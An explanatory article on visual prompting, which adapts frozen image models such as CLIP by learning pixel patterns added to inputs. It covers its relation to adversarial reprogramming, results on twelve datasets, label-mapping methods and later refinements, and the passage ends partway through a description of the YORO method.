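# Hyojin Bahng and Phillip Isola's work on visual prompting

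## Changing a model's input instead of its weights

Visual prompting adapts a trained image-recognition model to a new task by altering its input images. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the millions of numbers set during training, do not change. In *Visual Prompting* (2022), Hyojin Bahng, Ali Jahanian, Swami Sankaranarayanan and Phillip Isola, all at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether adding pixels to the input images is enough on its own to adapt a frozen model. Their method learns one pattern of pixels per task and adds it to every image. It worked well for CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with text, and poorly for ordinary image classifiers.

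### How CLIP classifies an image

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of answers. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically has 1,000 outputs, one per category. OpenAI explained in its announcement of CLIP that anyone who wants to use such a classifier for a different task must build a new dataset, add a new output layer and train the model further.

CLIP has no such list. Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs. Given an image, the model had to pick out which of 32,768 text snippets had accompanied it. After training, a photograph's vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector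 of a sentence that describes it.

To classify an image, someone writes one sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". This sentence is the text prompt. The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$. For each class $k$, CLIP then computes the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

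$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability wins:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a scaling factor that CLIP acquires in training, with a ceiling of 100.

In an example with invented numbers, CLIP has to classify a blurry photograph of a cat as a dog, cat or horse. The cosine similarities are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.21. With $\tau = 100$ these become 25, 24 and 21, and softmax gives 72% for dog, 27% for cat and 1% for horse, so CLIP gets it wrong. Adding a pattern of pixels to the photograph changes the image's vector but not the vectors of the three sentences. If the similarities become 0.24, 0.26 and 0.21, cat gets 88% and dog 12%. A visual prompt only has to produce shifts of this kind, which here were one or two hundredths.

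CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is its accuracy with text prompts alone, without any training on the task. It is often high but sometimes very low, which left plenty of room for adaptation methods to improve it. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image, and that it classified 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Accuracy also depended on how the prompts were worded, and finding good wording could take trial and error.

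### Fine-tuning, linear probes and prompts

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a new task, which changes its weights. It requires access to all of the weights and produces a separate copy of the model for each task.

A linear probe leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user runs images through the frozen model, takes its features (usually the activations of the second-to-last layer) and trains a linear classifier on them. This requires access to the model's internal features. The method takes little compute and is often accurate, but the gain may not extend to other datasets. When OpenAI trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy across seven other datasets meant to measure robustness did not improve.

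Prompting changes only the input, so anyone who can send the model an image can use an existing prompt. Bahng and colleagues emphasized this, since end users typically control a system's input, while its operator usually controls the weights and outputs. They gave the example of a pedestrian who wears a visual prompt that makes cars' vision systems more likely to detect them, which requires no access to the cars.

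The example leaves out how the pattern is found. Bahng and colleagues used gradients, which are calculated backwards through the whole model to work out how each pixel should change. Calculating them requires access to the model's weights, even though the weights stay fixed. The 2022 method therefore needs that access to make a visual prompt, but not to use one. Later methods can make prompts with black-box access, where one sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

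### The inspiration from language models

People steer large language models by putting an instruction and perhaps a few examples in front of the text. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the prompts take effort to write and can perform much worse than fine-tuning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) report that GPT-3 with a written prompt scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, while a fine-tuned T5 model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3 scored 89.3.

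One way to close the gap is to prompt the model with learned vectors instead of words. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) observed that context can steer a language model without any change to its parameters. For example, putting "Barack" first makes the model rate "Obama" as a far more likely next word. Since the model converts every word into a vector, the context can also consist of vectors that match no word. Li and Liang found these vectors using gradient descent, which reduces error in many small steps. This trained only about 0.1% as many parameters as fine-tuning. It did about as well as fine-tuning at turning data tables into text and better when examples were scarce, but somewhat worse at summarising articles.

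Li and Liang inserted their vectors at every layer of the model. Lester and colleagues simplified the method by putting them only at the input, and called it "prompt tuning". For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers per task. Prompt tuning matched fine-tuning at that size but performed worse on smaller models. Lester and colleagues also found that it performed better than fine-tuning when the test data came from a different domain than the training data. Bahng and colleagues later made the weaker claim that visual prompts, which are made of pixels, came closer to the accuracy of linear probes under such a shift.

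Learned vectors of this kind are known as soft prompts, and Bahng and colleagues named both papers as their inspiration. The approach suits images because pixel values are nearly continuous, so an optimiser can adjust them directly. There is also little alternative, because although a person can write a helpful sentence, nobody knows what to draw on a satellite photograph to help a model tell a river from a motorway.

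The analogy between pixel patterns and soft prompts is imperfect, because pixel patterns are easier to supply to a model. A soft prompt corresponds to no text, so nobody can type it, and using one means inserting vectors directly into the model instead of choosing words from its vocabulary. A pixel pattern can be saved in an ordinary image file.

### The same procedure as an attack

Four years earlier, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) had described nearly the same procedure and presented it as a security problem. Most earlier attacks on image models tried to cause mistakes, for instance by slightly changing a photograph of a cat so that the model answers "computer". Elsayed and colleagues, then at Google Brain, wanted to make someone else's model do useful work for the attacker. Their concerns included the theft of computing resources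 and the use of a company's model for tasks the company forbids.

Write $f$ for what the model already does and $g$ for the task the attacker wants done. The attacker needs one function, $h_f$, that turns an input for the new task into something the model accepts, and another, $h_g$, that turns the model's answer into an answer for the new task, so that

$$h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x}))) \approx g(\tilde{x})$$

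for every input $\tilde{x}$. Elsayed and colleagues kept both functions simple. $h_f$ placed a small image in the middle of a large learned frame, identical for all inputs, and $h_g$ was a fixed assignment of old labels to new ones.

In their simplest experiment, the small images showed between one and ten white squares, and the first ten ImageNet labels stood for the ten possible counts, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The six ImageNet classifiers had not been trained to count, but with the learned frame around the image they counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of cases. With other frames, the same classifiers identified handwritten digits (95% to 97.5% correct on test images) and, less accurately, classified the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset (59% to 69%).

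The frame is the same for every image and contains no information about the image inside it, so it is odd that this works. In a linear model, the frame would be useless. The output would be $v_{\tilde{x}}^\top \tilde{x} + v_\theta^\top \theta$, where $\theta$ is the frame and the two $v$'s are the model's weights on image and frame. The second term is constant, so it can shift the model towards one answer for all images but cannot change how the model processes any of them. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the frame can change the effect of the image's own pixels.

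It is less clear whether the method draws on what a model has learned. Elsayed and colleagues also attacked networks with random, untrained weights, and on handwritten digits five of the six reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, which suggested that the original training was important. But in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), Englert and Lazić reprogrammed untrained networks to read digits almost as accurately as trained ones. To do this, they had to suitably initialise the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. At least for easy tasks, then, a prompt's success is weak evidence that it uses the model's knowledge. Englert and Lazić wrote that it is still largely a mystery when and why reprogramming is possible.

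### Two versions of one paper

The first version of the MIT paper, from March 2022, was titled "Visual Prompting: Modifying Pixel Space to Adapt Pre-trained Models" and proposed "a new paradigm" for adapting vision models. It discussed adversarial examples. Bahng and colleagues wrote that their method was different because it learned a single perturbation for a whole dataset, but Elsayed and colleagues had already done this.

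The second version, in June, came with a change log in which the authors admitted they had overlooked the literature on adversarial reprogramming. They wrote that visual prompting for vision models "is essentially the same as adversarial reprogramming!" They withdrew their claims of methodological novelty and thanked the researcher Seong Joon Oh and Twitter users for pointing out the connection. The paper's final title, *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, is correspondingly modest.

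Others had also already put the attack to good use. Englert and Lazić list earlier work that reprogrammed models to classify medical images, predict the toxicity of molecules and label time series. The remaining contribution was mostly empirical and centred on CLIP. The concession in the change log covers "vision models", meaning ordinary classifiers, for which the MIT group had assigned labels arbitrarily, as Elsayed and colleagues did. CLIP needs no such assignment because the text prompts name the new classes directly, and a learned pixel pattern can work together with them. Bahng and colleagues tested this on twelve datasets and on three more whose test images came from different places than the training images, such as other hospitals. They also ran three ordinary classifiers for comparison and examined which datasets, prompt shapes and output rules made the method succeed.

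The abstract's main claim also narrowed. The March version stated that visual prompting performed "on par with linear probing", without limiting the claim to any model, although linear probes had more than double its average accuracy on each of the three ordinary classifiers. The final version describes visual prompting as "particularly effective for CLIP", which fits the results much better.

### Three things called visual prompting

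The name "visual prompting" has since spread to other techniques. In their survey *Prompt-Based Adaptation in Large-Scale Vision Models*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers frequently use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They propose sorting the methods by whether the prompt enters the model as pixels or as tokens (the vectors that a transformer processes), and by whether it is fixed, learned or generated for each image. The MIT method is a learned prompt at the pixel level. The survey's general formula also allows for a trained output layer, which Bahng and colleagues did not use, so two methods in the same category may not be directly comparable.

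Visual prompt tuning works at the token level. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) added learned vectors to this sequence, either before the first layer only or before every layer, and trained a linear classifier on top. Adding fifty vectors at every layer increases a mid-sized model's parameters by about 0.5%. The version that adds vectors at every layer beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks. The learned vectors enter after the model has converted the image into vectors, so using them requires access to the model's internals, and a user couldn't supply them in an image file. Jia and colleagues still describe the method as modifying the input, which probably explains some of the confusion.

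"Visual prompting" also commonly refers to adding marks that a person might draw. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that a plain red circle around part of an image steers CLIP towards that part without further training. In one test, CLIP had to match the names of a bird's body parts to locations in a photograph. It got 58% right with red circles, compared with 26% when the researchers cropped the image around each location and 8% by chance. They attribute this to CLIP having learned the convention from the internet, where people sometimes circle things in red. CLIP seems to have learned some of the associations too, since a red circle around a person made it more likely to match them with "criminal" or "missing person". In the survey's scheme, such marks are fixed prompts at the pixel level. Unlike a learned pattern, which sets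 a task, a circle indicates a place in the image and has a meaning that people recognise.

Drawn marks are now common in work on models that answer questions about images. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) presents SelfMark, a method in which the model produces its own marks and a frozen vision encoder then processes them. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions about marked points and found that the style of the marker could change accuracy by up to 21%. Llama 4 Scout was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging which of two points was closer to the camera when the markers were red, but Gemini was better when they were blue.

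## How the pixel prompt is learned and what it achieved

Bahng and colleagues write the visual prompt as $v_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable values, and the model's frozen weights as $\theta$. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the objective is

$$\max_{\phi} P_{\theta;\phi}(y \mid x + v_\phi)$$

Training searches for the pixel values that make the model give the highest probability to the correct labels of the training images.

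### One training step

Take EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten classes, such as rivers and forests. The ten text prompts stay the same throughout, so CLIP's text encoder only has to process them once. Each training step then uses a batch of 256 images:

1. Resize the images to 224 × 224 pixels and add the current visual prompt to each.
2. Run the image encoder and convert the cosine similarities into class probabilities.
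3. Compute the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ averaged over the batch, where $p_y$ is the probability that CLIP gave to the correct class.
4. Calculate backwards through the model how the cross-entropy would change with each value in the prompt, and adjust only those values.

For the blurry cat in the earlier example, the cross-entropy is 1.33 when CLIP gives "cat" 27% and 0.13 when it gives "cat" 88%. If $L$ is the cross-entropy of the batch, the adjustment is

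$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi L$ is an average over 256 images that share one prompt, so a change that helps some images and harms others largely cancels out.

Bahng and colleagues trained the prompt with plain stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate started at 40 and fell along a cosine curve. Learning rates for a network's weights are usually well below 1, but the prompt probably needed larger steps because a single pixel has little effect on the output. Training ran for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), or about 53,000 steps for EuroSAT. Each step has to run the whole model again because changing the prompt changes the features, whereas a linear probe can reuse features computed once.

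### "Only a few pixels"

The prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide along the edges of the image. With $C$ colour channels, height $H$, width $W$ and frame width $p$, its size is

$$2Cp(H + W - 2p) = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 30 \cdot (224 + 224 - 60) = 69{,}840$$

The frame has three values for each of its 23,280 pixels, which make up 46% of the image. The abstract of the paper's first version stated that "changing only a few pixels is enough", which is hard to reconcile with a frame of that size.

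The prompt is also larger than most linear probes. CLIP's image vectors have 512 numbers here, so a linear probe for ten classes needs about 5,000 weights. *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?* (Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues, 2024) lists the same figure for EuroSAT. The visual prompt has fourteen times as many parameters. A probe needs another 512 weights for each additional class, while the prompt stays the same size, so the two are equal at about 136 classes. Of the twelve datasets in the main experiment, only SUN397, with 397 kinds of scene, has more classes than this. Both methods train far fewer parameters than fine-tuning, which adjusts all 151 million of CLIP's weights.

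### Results on twelve datasets

The main experiment used a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Adding a visual prompt raised its average accuracy over twelve datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%. Linear probes averaged 83.1% and fine-tuning 86.9%. The results varied a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | Text prompt only | With visual prompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
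|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.1% | 88.4% | 65.4% | 95.7% |
| CLEVR (counting objects) | 20.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 63.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 61.9% | 70.3% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 79.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

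SVHN, CLEVR and EuroSAT account for about 70% of the total improvement over text prompts. On the other nine datasets the visual prompt added just under 10 points on average, and on Food101 it slightly lowered accuracy.

These three are also the only datasets on which the visual prompt beat the linear probe. The margin on EuroSAT was only 1.1 points, so the fairly small gap between the overall averages depends on SVHN and CLEVR. Without those two, the visual prompt averages 76.8% and the linear probe 86.6%, so the prompted model makes about 1.7 times as many mistakes. The final version of the paper describes visual prompting as competitive with linear probes, which is true of a few unusual datasets but too generous as a general description.

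Much of the 83-point gain on SVHN reflects how badly text prompts alone worked there. With them, CLIP scored 5.1%, while guessing uniformly among ten digits would give 10%. Other groups got somewhat higher figures from text prompts alone: 11.0% for the same version of CLIP in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), and 13.7% for a similar one in *Diversity-Aware Meta Visual Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Starting from 11% would reduce the average improvement over the twelve datasets by only half a point.

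A visual prompt may beat a linear probe because it can change what the network computes from an image. CLIP's text vectors already act as the weights of a linear classifier. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given visual prompt, the class scores are a linear function of the image vector even in methods that combine many sentences per class with fixed weights. A linear probe replaces the text vectors with trained weights and leaves the image vectors alone, while a visual prompt keeps the text vectors and changes the image vectors. If the original image vectors contain little usable information about which digit is in the picture, no linear classifier can recover it, but a prompt might make that information available. This would explain the results on SVHN and CLEVR, where the probes did poorly and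 fine-tuning reached about 95%.

Bahng and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that prompting in pixel space works across many datasets and models, not to achieve the best performance. They conceded that it does worse than linear probes "in some cases". On CLIP, it did worse in nine cases out of twelve. A 24-point increase from one fixed pattern is good evidence that the mechanism works, but a user with plenty of labelled images and access to CLIP's features would usually do better with a linear probe.

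Visual prompts compare better with linear probes when there are few labelled images. When Bahng and colleagues trained on 1 to 16 images per class, linear probes overfitted and often fell below zero-shot accuracy, while visual prompts remained accurate. Wu and colleagues likewise found that visual prompts beat linear probes on average with only 1% to 10% of the training data.

Visual prompting performed much worse on ordinary classifiers. Bahng and colleagues tested a ResNeXt trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, a model called BiT-M trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures, and a standard ResNet-50. Visual prompts averaged 32.4%, 32.6% and 25.7% accuracy, compared with 71.7%, 72.6% and 72.5% for linear probes. On SUN397, none of the three prompted models exceeded 3%. The arbitrary assignment of labels partly explains the poor results. Even so, visual prompts beat linear probes on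 SVHN and CLEVR for two of the three models.

### Which datasets benefit

Bahng and colleagues proposed two explanations for the uneven results. One is that a visual prompt makes unfamiliar images more like the images the model trained on, so it should help most with unusual data. The other is that a single pattern cannot suit a very diverse set of images.

The improvement over text prompts was generally larger for datasets unlike ImageNet and for visually uniform ones. They measured how unlike ImageNet each dataset was by comparing it with 100,000 ImageNet photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which estimates how far apart two collections of images are in a trained network's feature space. They measured variety with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, averaged over random pairs from the same dataset.

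This is weak evidence of causation because it rests on only twelve datasets. Even an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.04 to 0.87. The datasets also differ in other ways that could explain the gains. SVHN, CLEVR and EuroSAT have only eight to ten classes each, and CLIP's initial accuracy was 40% or less on all three, which left a lot of room for improvement.

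Another experiment suggests that CLIP's starting accuracy itself affects how much visual prompts help. Using only EuroSAT, Bahng and colleagues varied the wording of the text prompts and found that visual prompts added more when the wording was worse. The images stayed the same, so neither FID nor LPIPS can explain the difference. ImageNet is also only a stand-in for CLIP's own training data.

Tsao and colleagues later compared visual prompts with linear probes, which avoids the problem of low zero-shot scores. They built a statistical score to estimate which of the two would fit a dataset better. With trained prompts on CLIP, the score's ranking of twelve datasets had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by visual prompts' actual advantage, and visual prompts did better on unfamiliar data. These results support the first explanation, but they are only partly independent evidence because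 the linear-probe accuracies came from Bahng and colleagues' paper.

Bahng and colleagues compared prompt designs on only one dataset, EuroSAT. They tested a square patch at a random location, a square patch at a fixed location and a frame. The fixed patch and the frame did better than the random patch, and their accuracy rose with size up to about 70,000 values, then fell. The 30-pixel frame did best, so the group used it throughout, although other datasets may well favour other sizes.

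They also found that changing a single pixel, the same one in every image, raised CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT by 3 points. This may be less significant than it sounds, because when a model is right only 40% of the time, many images are probably close to the boundary between two classes, and a very small shift can move some of them to the correct side.

### Later changes to the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested the idea about variety more directly by giving different images different prompts. Their method, DAM-VP, runs a sample of training images through the frozen model without a prompt, groups them by the similarity of their features, and trains a separate frame for each group. A new image gets the frame of the nearest group. Each frame starts from a "meta-prompt" that Huang and colleagues trained on six other datasets.

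On an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet, grouping alone raised accuracy from 41.2% to 63.3% on CUB200, a set of 200 bird species, and from 59.9% to 81.5% on flowers. On SVHN it only went from 87.9% to 88.2%. This is what the explanation about variety predicts, and it is better evidence than a correlation because Huang and colleagues changed the method and kept the dataset the same. But there are complications:

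- The number of groups depends on how varied the dataset is, so a uniform dataset such as SVHN gets few groups, or only one, and its result could hardly change.
- Assigning a bird to a group already narrows down its species, so some of the gain may come from the choice of frame and not from the frame itself.

With CLIP, DAM-VP averaged 77.9% over ten datasets, compared with 73.4% for a single prompt and 82.8% for linear probes. It is less simple than the original method, which adds one saved pattern to every image, because choosing a frame requires an extra run of the model and access to its features.

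Wu and colleagues kept a single frame but changed its placement and training. They shrank the image to 164 × 164 pixels and put the frame around it, so it no longer covered the image's edges. They also borrowed two techniques from research on adversarial attacks: varying the training images, for which simple mirror flips worked best, and dividing the gradient by its length. On twelve datasets, eleven of them from the 2022 experiment, their method reached 82.5% accuracy with CLIP, compared with 76.5% for the original method and 80.3% for linear probes. With the image at full size, accuracy was 80.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the training changes.

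The 2022 prompts used the same frame width for every dataset. *AutoVP* (Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of frame width, frozen model and method for converting the model's outputs into labels. It briefly trains many of the 222 possible combinations, drops the weak ones and trains the best one fully. It can also adjust the size of the image within the frame by gradient descent.

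With CLIP as the fixed model, AutoVP averaged 80.6% over twelve datasets, compared with 76.0% for the original method and 79.9% for linear probes. It chose a frame narrower than 30 pixels for nine of the twelve. However, AutoVP picked its settings by their accuracy on the test images, which tends to inflate the results. SVHN also has a large effect again, and without it linear probes lead by 81.2% to 79.5%.

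AutoVP also trained a linear layer on CLIP's outputs for eight of the datasets, so the visual prompt alone does not explain its results. To isolate the prompt's effect, Tsao and colleagues removed it and kept the rest. Accuracy fell on most datasets with CLIP, but rose on nine of the twelve with ResNet-18, a small ordinary classifier.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoR-VP*, objected to the frame itself. A 30-pixel frame touches only 24 of the 49 patches in ViT-B/32, and its values are independent of each other even where neighbouring patches show parts of one object. LoR-VP instead adds a pattern to the whole image. For each colour channel, the pattern is the product of two thin matrices:

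$$v = B A, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{224 \times 4}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{4 \times 224}$$

LoR-VP's prompt can change every pixel, but its rows and columns share information, so it has 5,376 values, about a thirteenth as many as the 2022 frame. LoR-VP beat AutoVP by 3.1 points on average across seven network architectures and four datasets, and trained up to six times faster.

Like AutoVP, though, LoR-VP also trains the output side. It puts a linear probe on top of the prompted model, a combination that Bahng and colleagues had suggested for future work. Jin and colleagues measured each part's contribution on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For three ordinary classifiers, most of the accuracy came from the linear probe, which alone reached 82.8%, 86.5% and 65.2%. Adding the visual prompt raised these figures by 1.7, 1.7 and 3.1 points.

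*You Only Reprogram Once*, by Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), goes further and skips training the prompt. It uses a single pass through the training images to calculate a linear rule that turns the model's original outputs into new labels. With ResNet-18, this averaged 68.6% accuracy over twelve datasets, while a visual prompt and a linear output layer trained together for 200 epochs averaged 56.3%. SVHN was again the exception. With the ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs, the calculated rule reached only 56.5% on SVHN, compared with 85.7% for the trained prompt and output layer.

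## How the model's answer becomes a label

A visual prompt changes a frozen model's input, but the outputs keep their old meanings. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, and none of them stands for "river". Using it on satellite photographs therefore also requires a label mapping, a rule that turns the original outputs into labels for the new task. CLIP avoids most of this problem because its users name the new classes in text.

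For ordinary classifiers, Bahng and colleagues assigned each new class to an arbitrary ImageNet output and ignored the remaining outputs. They tested how much the assignment matters using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a small set of cat and dog photographs. When each animal was assigned an output with a similar meaning (chihuahua for dogs, for example), the prompted model classified every photograph correctly. Swapping the two outputs reduced accuracy to 62.5%.

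Without a prompt, a classifier that can tell cats from dogs would get nearly everything wrong under swapped labels, so the prompt probably did change many answers. Accuracy was still not far above chance. Bahng and colleagues suggested that this may explain why visual prompts worked so much worse on ordinary classifiers than on CLIP. A two-class toy task is weak evidence for that, but later work on label mapping supports it.

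With CLIP, the equivalent choice is the wording of the text prompt. On EuroSAT, visual prompts improved accuracy more when the text prompt was poorly worded, and Bahng and colleagues took this as a sign that a visual prompt can compensate for bad wording. Part of this is arithmetic, because if every wording ends up near the same accuracy, the ones that start lowest must gain the most. A better test is whether good wording still helps once the visual prompt is in place, and on some datasets it helps a lot.

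### Four ways to assign the labels

Suppose an ImageNet classifier has to sort automobiles from trucks, two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Someone runs 100 photographs of each through the classifier without a visual prompt and counts its top answers (the numbers are invented):

| Classifier's top answer | 100 trucks | 100 automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Moving van | 75 | 50 |
| Trailer truck | 25 | 5 |
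| Sports car | 0 | 45 |

**Arbitrary mapping** ignores these counts. The usual version pairs the two lists of classes in order, so "goldfish" means automobile and "ostrich" means truck.

**Frequency mapping** gives each new class the output that the classifier most often produces for it. Trucks get "moving van", which would also be the best choice for automobiles. But each output can serve only one class, so automobiles get "sports car", and the 50 automobiles that the classifier labels "moving van" count as trucks. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, found the same conflict over "moving van" in CIFAR-10.

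**Iterative mapping** repeats the count during training. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, noticed that the most frequent outputs change as the visual prompt changes. Suppose that after some training the classifier's top answer is "convertible" for 60 of the automobiles. A mapping fixed at the start would still map "sports car" to automobile. Chen and colleagues' method, ILM-VP, counts again on every pass through the training images and trains the prompt with the new mapping. The mapping changes mostly early in training, and it often settles on pairs that look alike, such as spear thistles with "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, and marigolds with "orange".

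**Bayesian mapping**, the method of Cai and colleagues, drops the one-to-one rule. Let $N_{s,t}$ be the number of training images of new class $t$ for which the classifier's top answer is $s$, and let $N_s$ be the number of times it gives that answer overall. The weight of output $s$ for class $t$ is

$$\omega_{s,t} \propto \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_s + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero, and the weights for each new class add up to one. In the example, 75 of the 125 "moving van" answers were for trucks, so before the final scaling that output counts 0.6 towards truck and 0.4 towards automobile, while "sports car" counts only towards automobile. Each new class's score is the weighted sum of all the original outputs. A refined version, BLM+, also counts high-ranking answers below the top one, in proportion to their probabilities.

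These rules have large effects. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Every row except the last uses a trained visual prompt.

| Label mapping | Flowers102 | OxfordPets | SVHN | Average of twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 11.0% | 9.3% | 73.5% | 27.2% |
| Frequency | 20.0% | 62.9% | 73.1% | 37.2% |
| Iterative (ILM-VP) | 27.9% | 65.4% | 75.2% | 40.6% |
| Bayesian | 44.4% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 45.3% |
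| Bayesian, BLM+ | 50.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 46.7% |
| Linear layer trained with the prompt | 76.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 56.3% |
| Linear probe, no visual prompt | 88.0% | 87.2% | 65.0% | 67.9% |

OxfordPets shares many breeds with ImageNet, and using the matching outputs alone raises accuracy from 9.3% to 62.9%. On SVHN the choice of rule makes little difference, presumably because no ImageNet category naturally matches a digit. Even the arbitrary mapping beats the linear probe there. On average, the best rule based on counting is 19.5 points more accurate than the arbitrary mapping, so the 2022 paper's results for ordinary classifiers understate what a visual prompt can do with a sensible mapping. Even with the best of these rules, however, visual prompts remain 21 points behind linear probes.

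### Better descriptions for CLIP

CLIP's users still have to choose a sentence for each class, and Chen and colleagues applied their iterative method to this choice. They combined each class name with 81 templates and used the training images to select a template for each class. This raised the accuracy of visually prompted CLIP from 70.0% to 83.7% on Flowers102 and from 56.8% to 63.9% on DTD, a texture dataset, but only from 96.4% to 96.9% on EuroSAT.

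So the visual prompt made up for mediocre wording on EuroSAT but not on flowers, where better wording added more than the visual prompt had added in the 2022 experiment (8.4 points). Some of the chosen templates make sense, such as "a close-up photo of a" for buttercups and "a pixelated photo of a" for rivers seen from space. Others, like "a photo of the dirty" for crab cakes, are harder to explain.

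Templates are limited because the sentences for two classes differ only in the class name. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models*, replaced them with descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Their method, AttrVR, uses one set of descriptions for the common features of each class and another for the features that set it apart from the other classes. For each image and class, AttrVR finds the three closest descriptions in each set and averages their six similarities to the image to get the class's score. It repeats the selection throughout training because changing the visual prompt can change which descriptions are closest.

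CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, which cuts images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, averaged 61.7% zero-shot accuracy over twelve datasets. The descriptions alone raised this to 68.2%. With 16 training images per class, a trained visual prompt with ordinary text prompts reached 75.7%, and AttrVR reached 77.7%.

A single visual prompt may not suit all of these descriptions. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025), Cai, Ye and colleagues added a trained prompt to a photograph of an artichoke. This moved the image closer to the description of the artichoke's petal colour but further from that of its stem and leaves. Training also favoured descriptions of shape, which matched the images well but did little to distinguish artichokes from globe thistles, since both are large, round and spiky.

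The DVP method sorts the descriptions into groups, usually three, and trains a separate visual prompt for each. The groups come either from a language model, which names relevant aspects such as colour or shape, or from automatic clustering of the text vectors. DVP then weights each description by how often it is among the closest matches for training images of its class.

DVP averaged 79.7% on ViT-B/16 over eleven datasets, compared with 78.5% for AttrVR. With only one visual prompt it reached 78.7%, so the additional prompts added one percentage point. They also require a fair amount of extra computation, because the image encoder has to process each image once per prompt.

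### Leaving the visual prompt untrained

All of these methods spend most of their computation on training the prompt's pixels. In September 2026, Li and colleagues questioned whether this is necessary. If a model does badly on a new task before prompt training, its outputs may lack the needed information, or the label mapping may use them poorly. Their paper *You Only Reprogram Once* presents YORO, a one-pass method that fits a better mapping instead of training the prompt.

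YORO treats the model's complete list of outputs as a vector $z$. For an ordinary classifier this has 1,000 entries. For CLIP it contains the image's similarity to every description of every class, with 20 descriptions per class. YORO assumes that the vectors for images of class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the outputs vary together within a class. Bayes' rule then gives each class the score

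$$g_c(z) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. The class with the highest score wins. This is linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences between classes that are small compared with the ordinary variation within a class.

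A single pass through the training images is enough to calculate the means and the covariance. The hard part is estimating $\Sigma$ from few examples. On Flowers102, CLIP's $z$ has 2,040 entries, but 16 images per class make only 1,632 images. YORO therefore mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{k}\,I$$

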